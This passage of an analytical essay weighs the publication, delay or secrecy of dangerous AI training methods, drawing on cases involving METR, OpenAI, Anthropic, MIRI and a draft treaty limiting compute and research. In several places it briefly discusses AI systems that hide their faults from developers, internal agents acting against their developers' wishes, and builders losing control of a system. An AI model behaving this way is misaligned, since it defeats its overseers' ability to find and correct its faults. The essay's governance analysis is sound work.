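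Chips are also harder to police. Few people have a legitimate use for plutonium, so an unexplained stock of it is alarming. Millions of AI chips are used to answer customers' questions, recommend videos and analyse medical scans, and their owners could use them to follow a dangerous recipe without buying anything. A chip can also be reused for one training run after another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that smuggled chips will be harder to detect at borders because they are not radioactive. Cloud companies could monitor their customers much as banks do, but that would not cover organisations that run their own chips.

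The comparison is weakest once somebody has trained the system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A country that gives away a bomb no longer has it, but a company whose weights leak still has them, as does everyone who downloads a copy. In the earlier 10^26 FLOP example, stolen weights would save someone with 16 chips about 500 years of training. A virus is a closer match because one sample can supply many laboratories, though somebody still has to transport it.

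In a compute overhang, AI resembles the bird flu case much more than the nuclear one, because many groups already have the equipment and may lack only the recipe. A laboratory could then sensibly apply the board's test by asking whether a reader could soon use the details to do serious harm, and whether people working on safety need them.

Even so, publishing an AI recipe would probably help defenders less than publishing the flu research did. Influenza evolves whether or not anyone studies it, so health officials may need to know about a mutation even if no terrorist knows about it. No natural process will train a neural network, so advance knowledge of an AI recipe helps only if somebody else would have found it. That knowledge must also help people build a defence, as knowing about a software flaw usually helps programmers fix it.

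Neither case is a guide to publishing a recipe whose physical barrier disappears within a decade. At the threefold and sixfold rates used earlier, a training run that costs $14 billion today would cost $14,000 in six and a half to ten years. By then, almost everyone could use a recipe that a laboratory had published because only a few giant companies could use it at the time.

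## What is lost when a recipe is withheld?

Both bird flu papers appeared in full because most of the American advisory board expected health officials to use them. A laboratory that withholds a recipe for advanced AI gives up a similar benefit, since outside safety researchers cannot look for faults in a method they have never seen. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the laboratory is being careful, and leaves it in sole control of whatever the recipe can produce. The public loses the ordinary benefits of open science, such as cheaper and better products, which Bostrom counts in favour of openness while advanced AI is still far off.

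### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research leads to more misuse or less. The same paper can help people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. Which effect is larger depends mainly on three things:

- Who would have the knowledge anyway. Publication changes little for attackers who would have made the discovery themselves or got it from other attackers. It also changes little for defenders who already knew.
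- Who can use it. A reader has to understand the paper and supply whatever it leaves out, such as money, equipment and practical skill.
- Whether a fix exists. A warning helps defenders only if some defence works and people can put it in place at a bearable cost.

Publication therefore matters most to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a publication help different people. A deep insight may help even very strong teams, if few scientists could have had it. Code mostly helps weaker teams, because a strong team could write its own after reading the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training run.

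The compute a recipe needs sets the lower edge of this zone. If it needs 10^28 FLOP, the few companies and governments with enough chips also employ many of the best researchers, so most of them might have found the recipe anyway. The main exception would be a rich government with many chips and few AI researchers. If it needs 10^22 FLOP, the zone includes thousands of universities, companies and criminal groups that could follow the recipe but would never have invented it.

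Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do, and should set aside the common defense that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, all ten publish, even if they would all have preferred that nobody did. In the model with two dates, R would then be short only because everyone assumed it was. Their advice suits a few leading companies that watch one another closely, but is less useful to a lone researcher whose restraint nobody would notice.

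### Why a recipe is harder to patch than software

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute about the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but held back the weights of its larger versions, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software company about a flaw before telling the public.

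OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the attack. The same year, two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

These arguments work well for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

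In some other fields, disclosure helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Disclosure helps even less in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

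Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw, and more like a flaw in physical locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People can't easily stop recognising one another by voice, and software that detected fake voices might have to monitor private calls. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. When the Grover team filtered out the generated articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect.

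Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not try to count the cases, and they leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. A paper could therefore make misuse worse and still be worth publishing.

They mainly discuss deliberate misuse, but the main fear about a recipe for general intelligence is that a careless builder will lose control of the system. In an appendix, they suggest treating careless users much like attackers, though with careless users, researchers can repair the technology itself. The table extends their comparison to a recipe.

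| What someone publishes | Who can provide a fix | How the fix takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | The software company, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Locksmiths, by replacing the locks | One building at a time |
| A way to make a virus more transmissible | Vaccine developers, if a vaccine is possible | Vaccination campaigns |
| A recipe for an AI that its builders cannot control | Safety researchers, if they can find a reliable method | Every builder has to choose to use it |

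A laboratory that finds a fault in its published recipe can't install the correction in other builders' data centres, the way a software company can install a patch on its customers' machines. Careful builders would probably adopt the correction, but careless ones might not, especially if it made training slower or the system less capable.

The timing of the fix therefore matters. In a hardware bottleneck, nobody has built the system yet, so a correction published three years later could still reach every builder before the first training run. In an overhang, the correction might arrive after several systems are already running. The laboratory would do better to find the fix first and publish it as part of the recipe, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggest for a text generator that tends to produce offensive writing.

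A laboratory that withholds a recipe may be unable to fix the recipe's faults on its own. This is a strong argument for publication, because a fix that thirty researchers in one company can't find might be obvious to somebody elsewhere.

### Building general AI in secret

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about the whole process of building general AI. His AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, predicts that the first company to build general AI will keep it secret for months while using it to develop stronger systems. Kokotajlo guessed that companies already waited three to nine months before announcing a new capability, and he expected the delay to grow because companies would fear public backlash, government intervention and faster competition.

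Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably approve a dangerous system by mistake. Some faults are easy to find and correct, but others make an AI try to hide them from its developers. Once the AI is more capable than its developers, a single such fault could be catastrophic.

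The more people review a recipe, the more likely one of them is to catch a fault in it. If each reviewer has an independent 1% chance of noticing a certain fault, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance of catching it, and 300 have a 95% chance. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, since adding people who know about a recipe also makes it more likely that one of them will release it. In both cases people's errors overlap, so the benefit of adding reviewers would be smaller than these figures suggest. But reviewers from outside the company probably share fewer of its blind spots than 30 colleagues within it do.

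Kokotajlo also worries that even if the system worked exactly as intended, the small group controlling it could use it to take over the government. Less drastically, its members might ask the AI how to avoid prosecution for risks they had taken earlier. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for well-meaning people to build general AI first. He now expects even they would be tempted to abuse it.

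He also used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn the important facts through espionage. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

None of this is an argument for giving everyone the recipe. Kokotajlo wants to keep the weights from terrorists, and calls his proposal a compromise between releasing everything and the secrecy he expects. His demands mostly concern other kinds of information:

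| Demand | What the public would learn | Could it reveal methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads promise not to build general AI in secret | Plans | Hardly |
| Once models reach a set score, companies publish their best internal results | Capabilities | It would show rivals what is possible |
| At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model in internal use | Capabilities and faults | Yes, because users could study or copy the models' outputs |
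| Companies publish a safety case and invite comments | Safety evidence | Partly, if the case depends on how they trained the model |
| Employees may criticise the safety case in public without approval | Safety evidence and disagreements | Occasionally, by accident |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. It is the hardest item on the list to separate from the recipe. A company might argue, for example, that its model has no hidden goals because of how it rewarded the model in training. Outsiders could not assess this argument without knowing something about the rewards.

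Kokotajlo concedes that his demands would help some bad actors learn things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials will make this harm sound worse than it is, because the most capable foreign governments will already be spying on the companies. This is a reasonable point about China, and RAND's researchers also doubt that companies can keep out a determined state. But it does not apply to smaller companies or criminal groups, which have no comparable spies. It is therefore a much better argument for publishing test scores than for publishing a recipe that a small group could use.

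### What METR could not publish about Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, an outside organization, examine some of its most closely guarded research data, but did not let METR publish most of what METR considered important. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

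METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It also saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and of efficiency gains in the company's methods, and data attributing progress to particular members of staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's list of this material and its acknowledgement that Anthropic considered a few things too sensitive to show even to METR.

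METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. The speed-up measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

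The public evidence allows quite different conclusions. When METR included models from every developer in the index, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. Readers would need the underlying data to know which of these figures to trust.

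Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed.

*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a statement on X in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were "commercially sensitive", and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risks that worried METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He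 thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said it was still weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

His safety argument is plausible. The companies most likely to use such a roadmap already have enormous numbers of chips, so a shortage of compute would not delay them for long. If the roadmap let a rival with a constant budget train equally good models with half the compute, the rival would gain about four months under the earlier catch-up formula, assuming sixfold yearly algorithmic progress. Several such improvements together could matter a good deal.

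METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Without seeing it, outsiders could not easily judge it for themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal for such an important question.

An earlier Anthropic document shows how a summary can mislead when readers can't see the evidence. The company's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97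 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Learning that the figure was 1.97 would hardly have helped a rival train a better model, but the difference mattered to anyone trying to judge the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

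Some outside reviews lose less when a recipe is withheld. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. One likely reason is that a study of whether agents misbehave can avoid most of the recipe, whereas a study of why research is speeding up has to examine the methods responsible.

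### Publishing a measurement without the method

Later in November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures gave "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety standards was more urgent.

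Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and to stay within them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. According to OpenAI, its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and further new abilities may appear between 0.70 and 0.68. If every company kept its figures secret, nobody could agree on such limits or notice when a company was approaching them.

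OpenAI did not explain how it had reduced the loss. The 13 numbers do not include an architecture, a dataset or a training procedure, so a competitor could not build anything from them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) still detected the sevenfold acceleration described earlier from those numbers. A company can therefore share at least some measurements that matter for safety while keeping nearly all of its recipe private.

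A competitor that had moved most of its researchers from pretraining to reasoning would learn from the figures that OpenAI had recently found large gains in pretraining, and might move some researchers back. This is a mild example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because the competitor would still have to find out where the gains came from.

More detailed measurements would help both the public and rivals. If OpenAI also published the compute used for each model, outsiders could tell how much of the improvement came from better methods. Competitors would also learn whether to spend their next billion dollars on chips or on research. A breakdown by technique would come close to the roadmap that McCandlish feared. METR had seen this kind of detail at Anthropic, while OpenAI released only the overall result.

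Other developers could follow OpenAI's example. Microsoft soon reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, according to thezvi. The two companies' figures are directly comparable because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens the same way. Most companies could not make this comparison.

thezvi also quotes Nathan Calvin, who urged Anthropic to release the same measurements and argued that OpenAI's decision showed they could not be very sensitive commercially. Calvin suspected that the unredacted METR report contained them, but had no inside information. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a number that costs one company little to reveal could cost another more. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason for silence. It had just sold shares to the public and was in a period of restricted communication until 14 December, and investors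 might have asked why its offering documents had left out such an important figure.

A published number is also not necessarily trustworthy. Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's models on its private code, and a company could lower its loss on such a test by training on more code of the same kind. OpenAI's post gives readers figures without an independent check. METR did check much of Anthropic's evidence, but could not show it to readers.

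### When safety and profit favour the same secret

McCandlish's two reasons for the redactions are closely connected. A method is commercially valuable because it would help a rival make better AI faster, and for the same reason its publication could make AI more dangerous. A company that cared only about safety might therefore redact many of the same pages as one that cared only about profit.

This makes it hard to learn much from a company's decision to keep a method secret. Suppose that 20% of a company's unpublished methods would be dangerous to release, and that the company always withholds these. If it also withholds 80% of the harmless ones for commercial reasons, a method it keeps secret has a 24% chance of being dangerous, barely more than the original 20%. If it had no commercial motive and withheld only 10% of the harmless ones, out of excessive caution, the chance would be 71%.

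The commercial motive does not show that the safety reason is false. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap would be equally strong if a charity had made it. But outsiders cannot check whether a particular redaction prevents a real danger without reading the redacted passage. They must trust the judgement of the company, which profits from secrecy.

Commercial interests can also favour openness. In 2016 Sutskever defended sharing OpenAI's research partly because it helped with recruitment. Publishing the loss figures in 2026 may also have benefited OpenAI, since it advertised the company's recent progress and promoted a measure it already used. Still, OpenAI says it gave its competitors useful information, which makes its stated safety motive somewhat more believable.

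The best evidence of a company's motives comes from decisions in which safety and profit conflict. A laboratory that found a dangerous method, kept it secret and also refused to use it in its own products would be giving up profit for safety. Anthropic has kept rivals from seeing what is speeding up its research, but presumably still benefits from it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. According to thezvi, the company states in the filing for its share sale that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

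## What lies between full publication and full secrecy?

Laboratories usually have options between publishing a whole recipe and hiding all of it. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can decide separately what to release, to whom and when. It can wait a year, describe what a model does without explaining how it trained the model, or show the details only to people it trusts. Governments can also take the decision away from laboratories by restricting the research by law.

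### Delay

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. In February 2019 it published a paper and a version with 124 million weights. It then released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. It did little to stop a capable group from building the model, because the paper had already explained the method. The two Brown University students published their copy of the full model in August, after using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had mainly withheld the weights, so the delay affected people who could not afford to train the model. To keep the recipe from people who could, OpenAI would have had to withhold the paper.

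Google DeepMind now holds back papers for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, in which a DeepMind researcher says, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Six months is a long time in this field, where DeepSeek took a little over four months to match OpenAI's o1.

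DeepMind's new rules may have led some researchers to leave, but the evidence is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that departures began rising relative to arrivals at about the time the company tightened its rules. But a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it rarely publishes research on making AI more capable, so they are unlikely to have left mainly to publish. Harm to the wider field is easier to believe. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, companies now keep private much research that they might once have shared, and this slows the exchange of ideas that helped the field grow.

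The two-date model can help determine how long to delay publishing a dangerous recipe. In one example, the hardware arrives in year 5 (H = 5) and others would find the recipe in year 9 (R = 9).

| When the laboratory publishes | First use | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 5 | 5 years |
| Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Year 5 | Year 5 | None |
| Year 7 | Year 7 | None |
| Never | Year 9 | None |

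Publishing in year 5 is the worst choice in the table, because the laboratory gives up all the preparation time without postponing first use. Each year of delay before H removes a year of preparation. After H, when there is an overhang, delay postpones first use by the same amount of time, until others find the recipe. The best choice in this model is therefore always to publish immediately or to keep the recipe secret for as long as possible.

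The main reason for a short delay, which the model leaves out, is that the laboratory might use the time to find a fault in the recipe or discover that the recipe needs far less hardware than expected. Wasil and colleagues also note that a laboratory can still publish later something it has withheld. This is a good reason to wait a few months when nobody is sure how much compute a recipe needs, but a weaker reason to wait for years in a bottleneck, because publishing later does not restore the preparation time lost.

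A researcher can also study a dangerous idea privately and publish the resulting safety work only after someone else publishes the idea. This doesn't speed up anyone's dangerous project, and some of the safety work is ready when people need it.

### Secrecy by default at MIRI

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing its research by default. Its *2018 update* (2018) explains that most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

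MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would help people aim a powerful AI at a chosen task, and it could not predict what else those concepts might be good for. It thought they might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Ideas like that would be safe to share. They might also resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph. In that case, publishing them could speed up the development of dangerous AI five or ten years later in a way that no reviewer would have foreseen.

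MIRI also expected secrecy to help its researchers think. Some had been avoiding promising ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were safe to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit staff and raise money, and that it would get less outside criticism and be less useful to other safety researchers, but it still expected to make faster progress overall.

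Two years later, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Secrecy may have contributed, since an outside critic might have spotted a flaw sooner, but ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly. Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy mattered here because they have not seen the work.

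The caution did make some sense for this project. Soares had hoped to find a foundation for AI that did not rely on today's training methods, and a system built on it might have needed far less compute than a language model. If so, success would have immediately created a compute overhang.

### Announcing results without methods

A laboratory can announce what it has achieved and keep the method secret. OpenAI did this with o1, and did something similar when it published its models' pretraining loss. The American biosecurity board at first wanted the bird flu papers to be published in the same way.

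In a bottleneck, such an announcement gives the public years of warning, but safety researchers learn much less from it than they would from the recipe. In an overhang, the announcement can be almost as dangerous as the recipe, because rivals who already have the hardware learn that a search will succeed. Judging by o1, they may finish that search within months.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), written for the staff of a small AI safety company, treats new ways to train networks faster as hazardous. It also addresses what Bostrom calls attention hazards by telling staff not to reveal that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, an already published technique if the purpose is faster training.

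### Sharing with selected people

Conjecture published its policy partly so that safety organisations could trust one another with secrets. Each secret project has a written list of the people who may know about it. Private projects can be shared within named groups, and anyone may discuss public ones. One coordinator knows about every project and normally has to agree when staff ask to start one as a secret. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including the company's leaders, loses their job.

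The lists are short because a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

This arithmetic also shows the risk of outside review. In the earlier example, 30 reviewers had a 26% chance of catching a fault in a recipe. If each of them also has a 1% chance of leaking the recipe, the chance that it gets out is also 26%. That risk could be worth taking in a bottleneck, since it would still be years before anybody could use the recipe. In an overhang it usually wouldn't be, unless the laboratory could find reviewers who were much more likely to notice a fault than to leak the recipe.

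Under Conjecture's policy, a private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. If five members each have an independent 10% chance of objecting to a harmless project by mistake, all five will approve it only 59% of the time. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one mistaken member can block publication rather than cause it. The policy deals mainly with accidental disclosure. To keep out determined spies, Conjecture would have needed something closer to RAND's upper security levels.

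Larger companies share secrets with selected outsiders too. Anthropic showed METR much more than it showed the public, although its redactions limited what METR could pass on. A company can also restrict access to a finished model. In early September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Those testers can use the model without learning how OpenAI trained it. Restricted access works better for models than for recipes because a company can cut off a tester who misbehaves but can't take back a method that a reviewer has learned.

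### Telling a government in private

A laboratory might instead warn a government and let officials decide what the public should know. Something like this happened in 2026, after AI systems made rapid progress on the mathematics of encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the National Security Agency what they were finding. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused. The findings stayed secret for months. In December, the agency publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption.

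The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says the companies had restricted access to the findings, but it announces no pause. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so nobody could have used them against real targets immediately.

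Goldwasser (2026), a prominent cryptographer, objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* argues that people make encryption schemes stronger by attacking them. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In other words, R is short. If so, a pause would leave defenders knowing less while others found the same weaknesses.

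Private disclosure has a clear advantage in cryptography, because an organisation can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack on the old kind works. The agency could therefore give useful advice and still keep the details secret. There is no equally simple advice for people worried about a recipe for general AI. A government that learned of such a recipe during a bottleneck could at least track who was buying chips and draft rules in time. In an overhang, other groups might use the recipe before officials had agreed on a response.

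The government might also want to use the recipe. Officials could do so without telling the public, which would give a small group the kind of unchecked power that worries Kokotajlo. Even in the encryption case, VandeHei's article describes the arrangement as "like a secret regulatory regime".

### MIRI's draft agreement

Everything described so far depends on laboratories choosing to be careful. MIRI now wants governments to compel them. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think building it with anything like today's understanding could well lead to human extinction, so they would halt progress towards it for as long as safety research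 needs, possibly decades.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run it from day to day. The main limits apply to training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval necessary |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run beforehand and open their code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
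| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the ban allows, and even DeepSeek-V3 used three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose such a low figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could still use existing models.

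Governments would enforce the training limits by controlling the chips. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. The researchers estimate that this many chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. (They assume less precise arithmetic than in the earlier examples, which makes the chips faster.) Countries would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and move them to monitored sites. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

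The agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general AI much more capable, or that greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to spread training over many places so that it escapes monitoring;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would divide this research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Countries would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so publishing a good recipe for general AI would be illegal. People who stumble on a dangerous recipe now have no obvious place to take it, so each country would also set up a secure way to report accidental forbidden discoveries.

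### Why chip limits need research limits

A limit on training compute protects people only as long as dangerous systems need more compute than it allows. If the limit is T and g is again the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, then after t years a legal training run can do what once took

T × g^t

The limit on unmonitored chips weakens in the same way. Governments could respond by lowering both limits every year, but they would soon be unable to lower them further. The table shows how soon at three of the rates discussed earlier.

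| Yearly algorithmic progress (g) | Years until 10^24 FLOP can do what took Grok 4 5 × 10^26 | Years until the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

At threefold progress, governments would be looking for individual chips in under three years. After that, they would have to start monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

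The table may overstate how fast the compute needed for small training runs falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past decade's progress helped mainly people with a lot of compute, so methods that save a lot of compute at 10^26 FLOP may save less at 10^24. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Governments would have some warning that their limits were failing if the compute needed fell steadily, but a single paper could make those limits obsolete almost immediately.

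Chip limits would not stop people from finding such methods. Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, had already found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half the innovations on the list described earlier. The agreement would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

An entirely different kind of AI would be even harder to control. If Byrnes is right about brain-like methods, training a human-level system might take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen unmonitored chips could do in under four months. The run would break the reporting rule, but no inspector would be watching, so only the limits on research could prevent it. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would fail if a method that needs so little hardware succeeded.

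In the model with two dates, chip limits delay H and research limits delay R. Research limits also help keep H from moving earlier, because every published improvement brings the hardware requirement closer to what people already own. A government that restricted chips but let laboratories publish freely would therefore be allowing its own researchers to undermine the chip limits.

### Objections to the draft agreement

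Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and say finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Research is harder to find than chips because a few people with a whiteboard and ordinary computers may be able to do it.

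The researchers answer that few people can do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Most AI researchers also want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This answer is fairly convincing for language models, which require large teams and many chips, but much less so for a brain-like method, whose inventors might not be among the 5,000.

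AI progress has already weakened the draft in another way. The draft mainly limits training, because in August 2025 running existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that models able to automate a substantial part of that research would also require controls on their use, which would be more invasive. By October 2026, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. An agreement signed now would have to specify what existing models may work on, as well as which new ones people may train.

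Scher and colleagues concede the objection about academic freedom. They call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", and defend it only as necessary, since capabilities would otherwise keep improving through better methods. They would leave research on specific applications alone, including drug discovery and climate modelling. That boundary would be hard to draw in practice, because a cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model might also work for language models.

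Such restrictions have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. No court has finally decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*. The United States also controlled the export of cryptography as a munition until 1996. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can adopt such rules, not that the rules will work.

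The power to decide which ideas people may study is also easy to abuse. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change the boundaries of forbidden research for up to 30 days in an emergency. Two governments would hold vetoes over everything else. An official who disliked a critic could declare the critic's research dangerous, and outsiders might not be allowed to see the evidence.

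Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting abuse by defining the powers narrowly, sharing them among countries and making their use transparent. Their comparison with the present course is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

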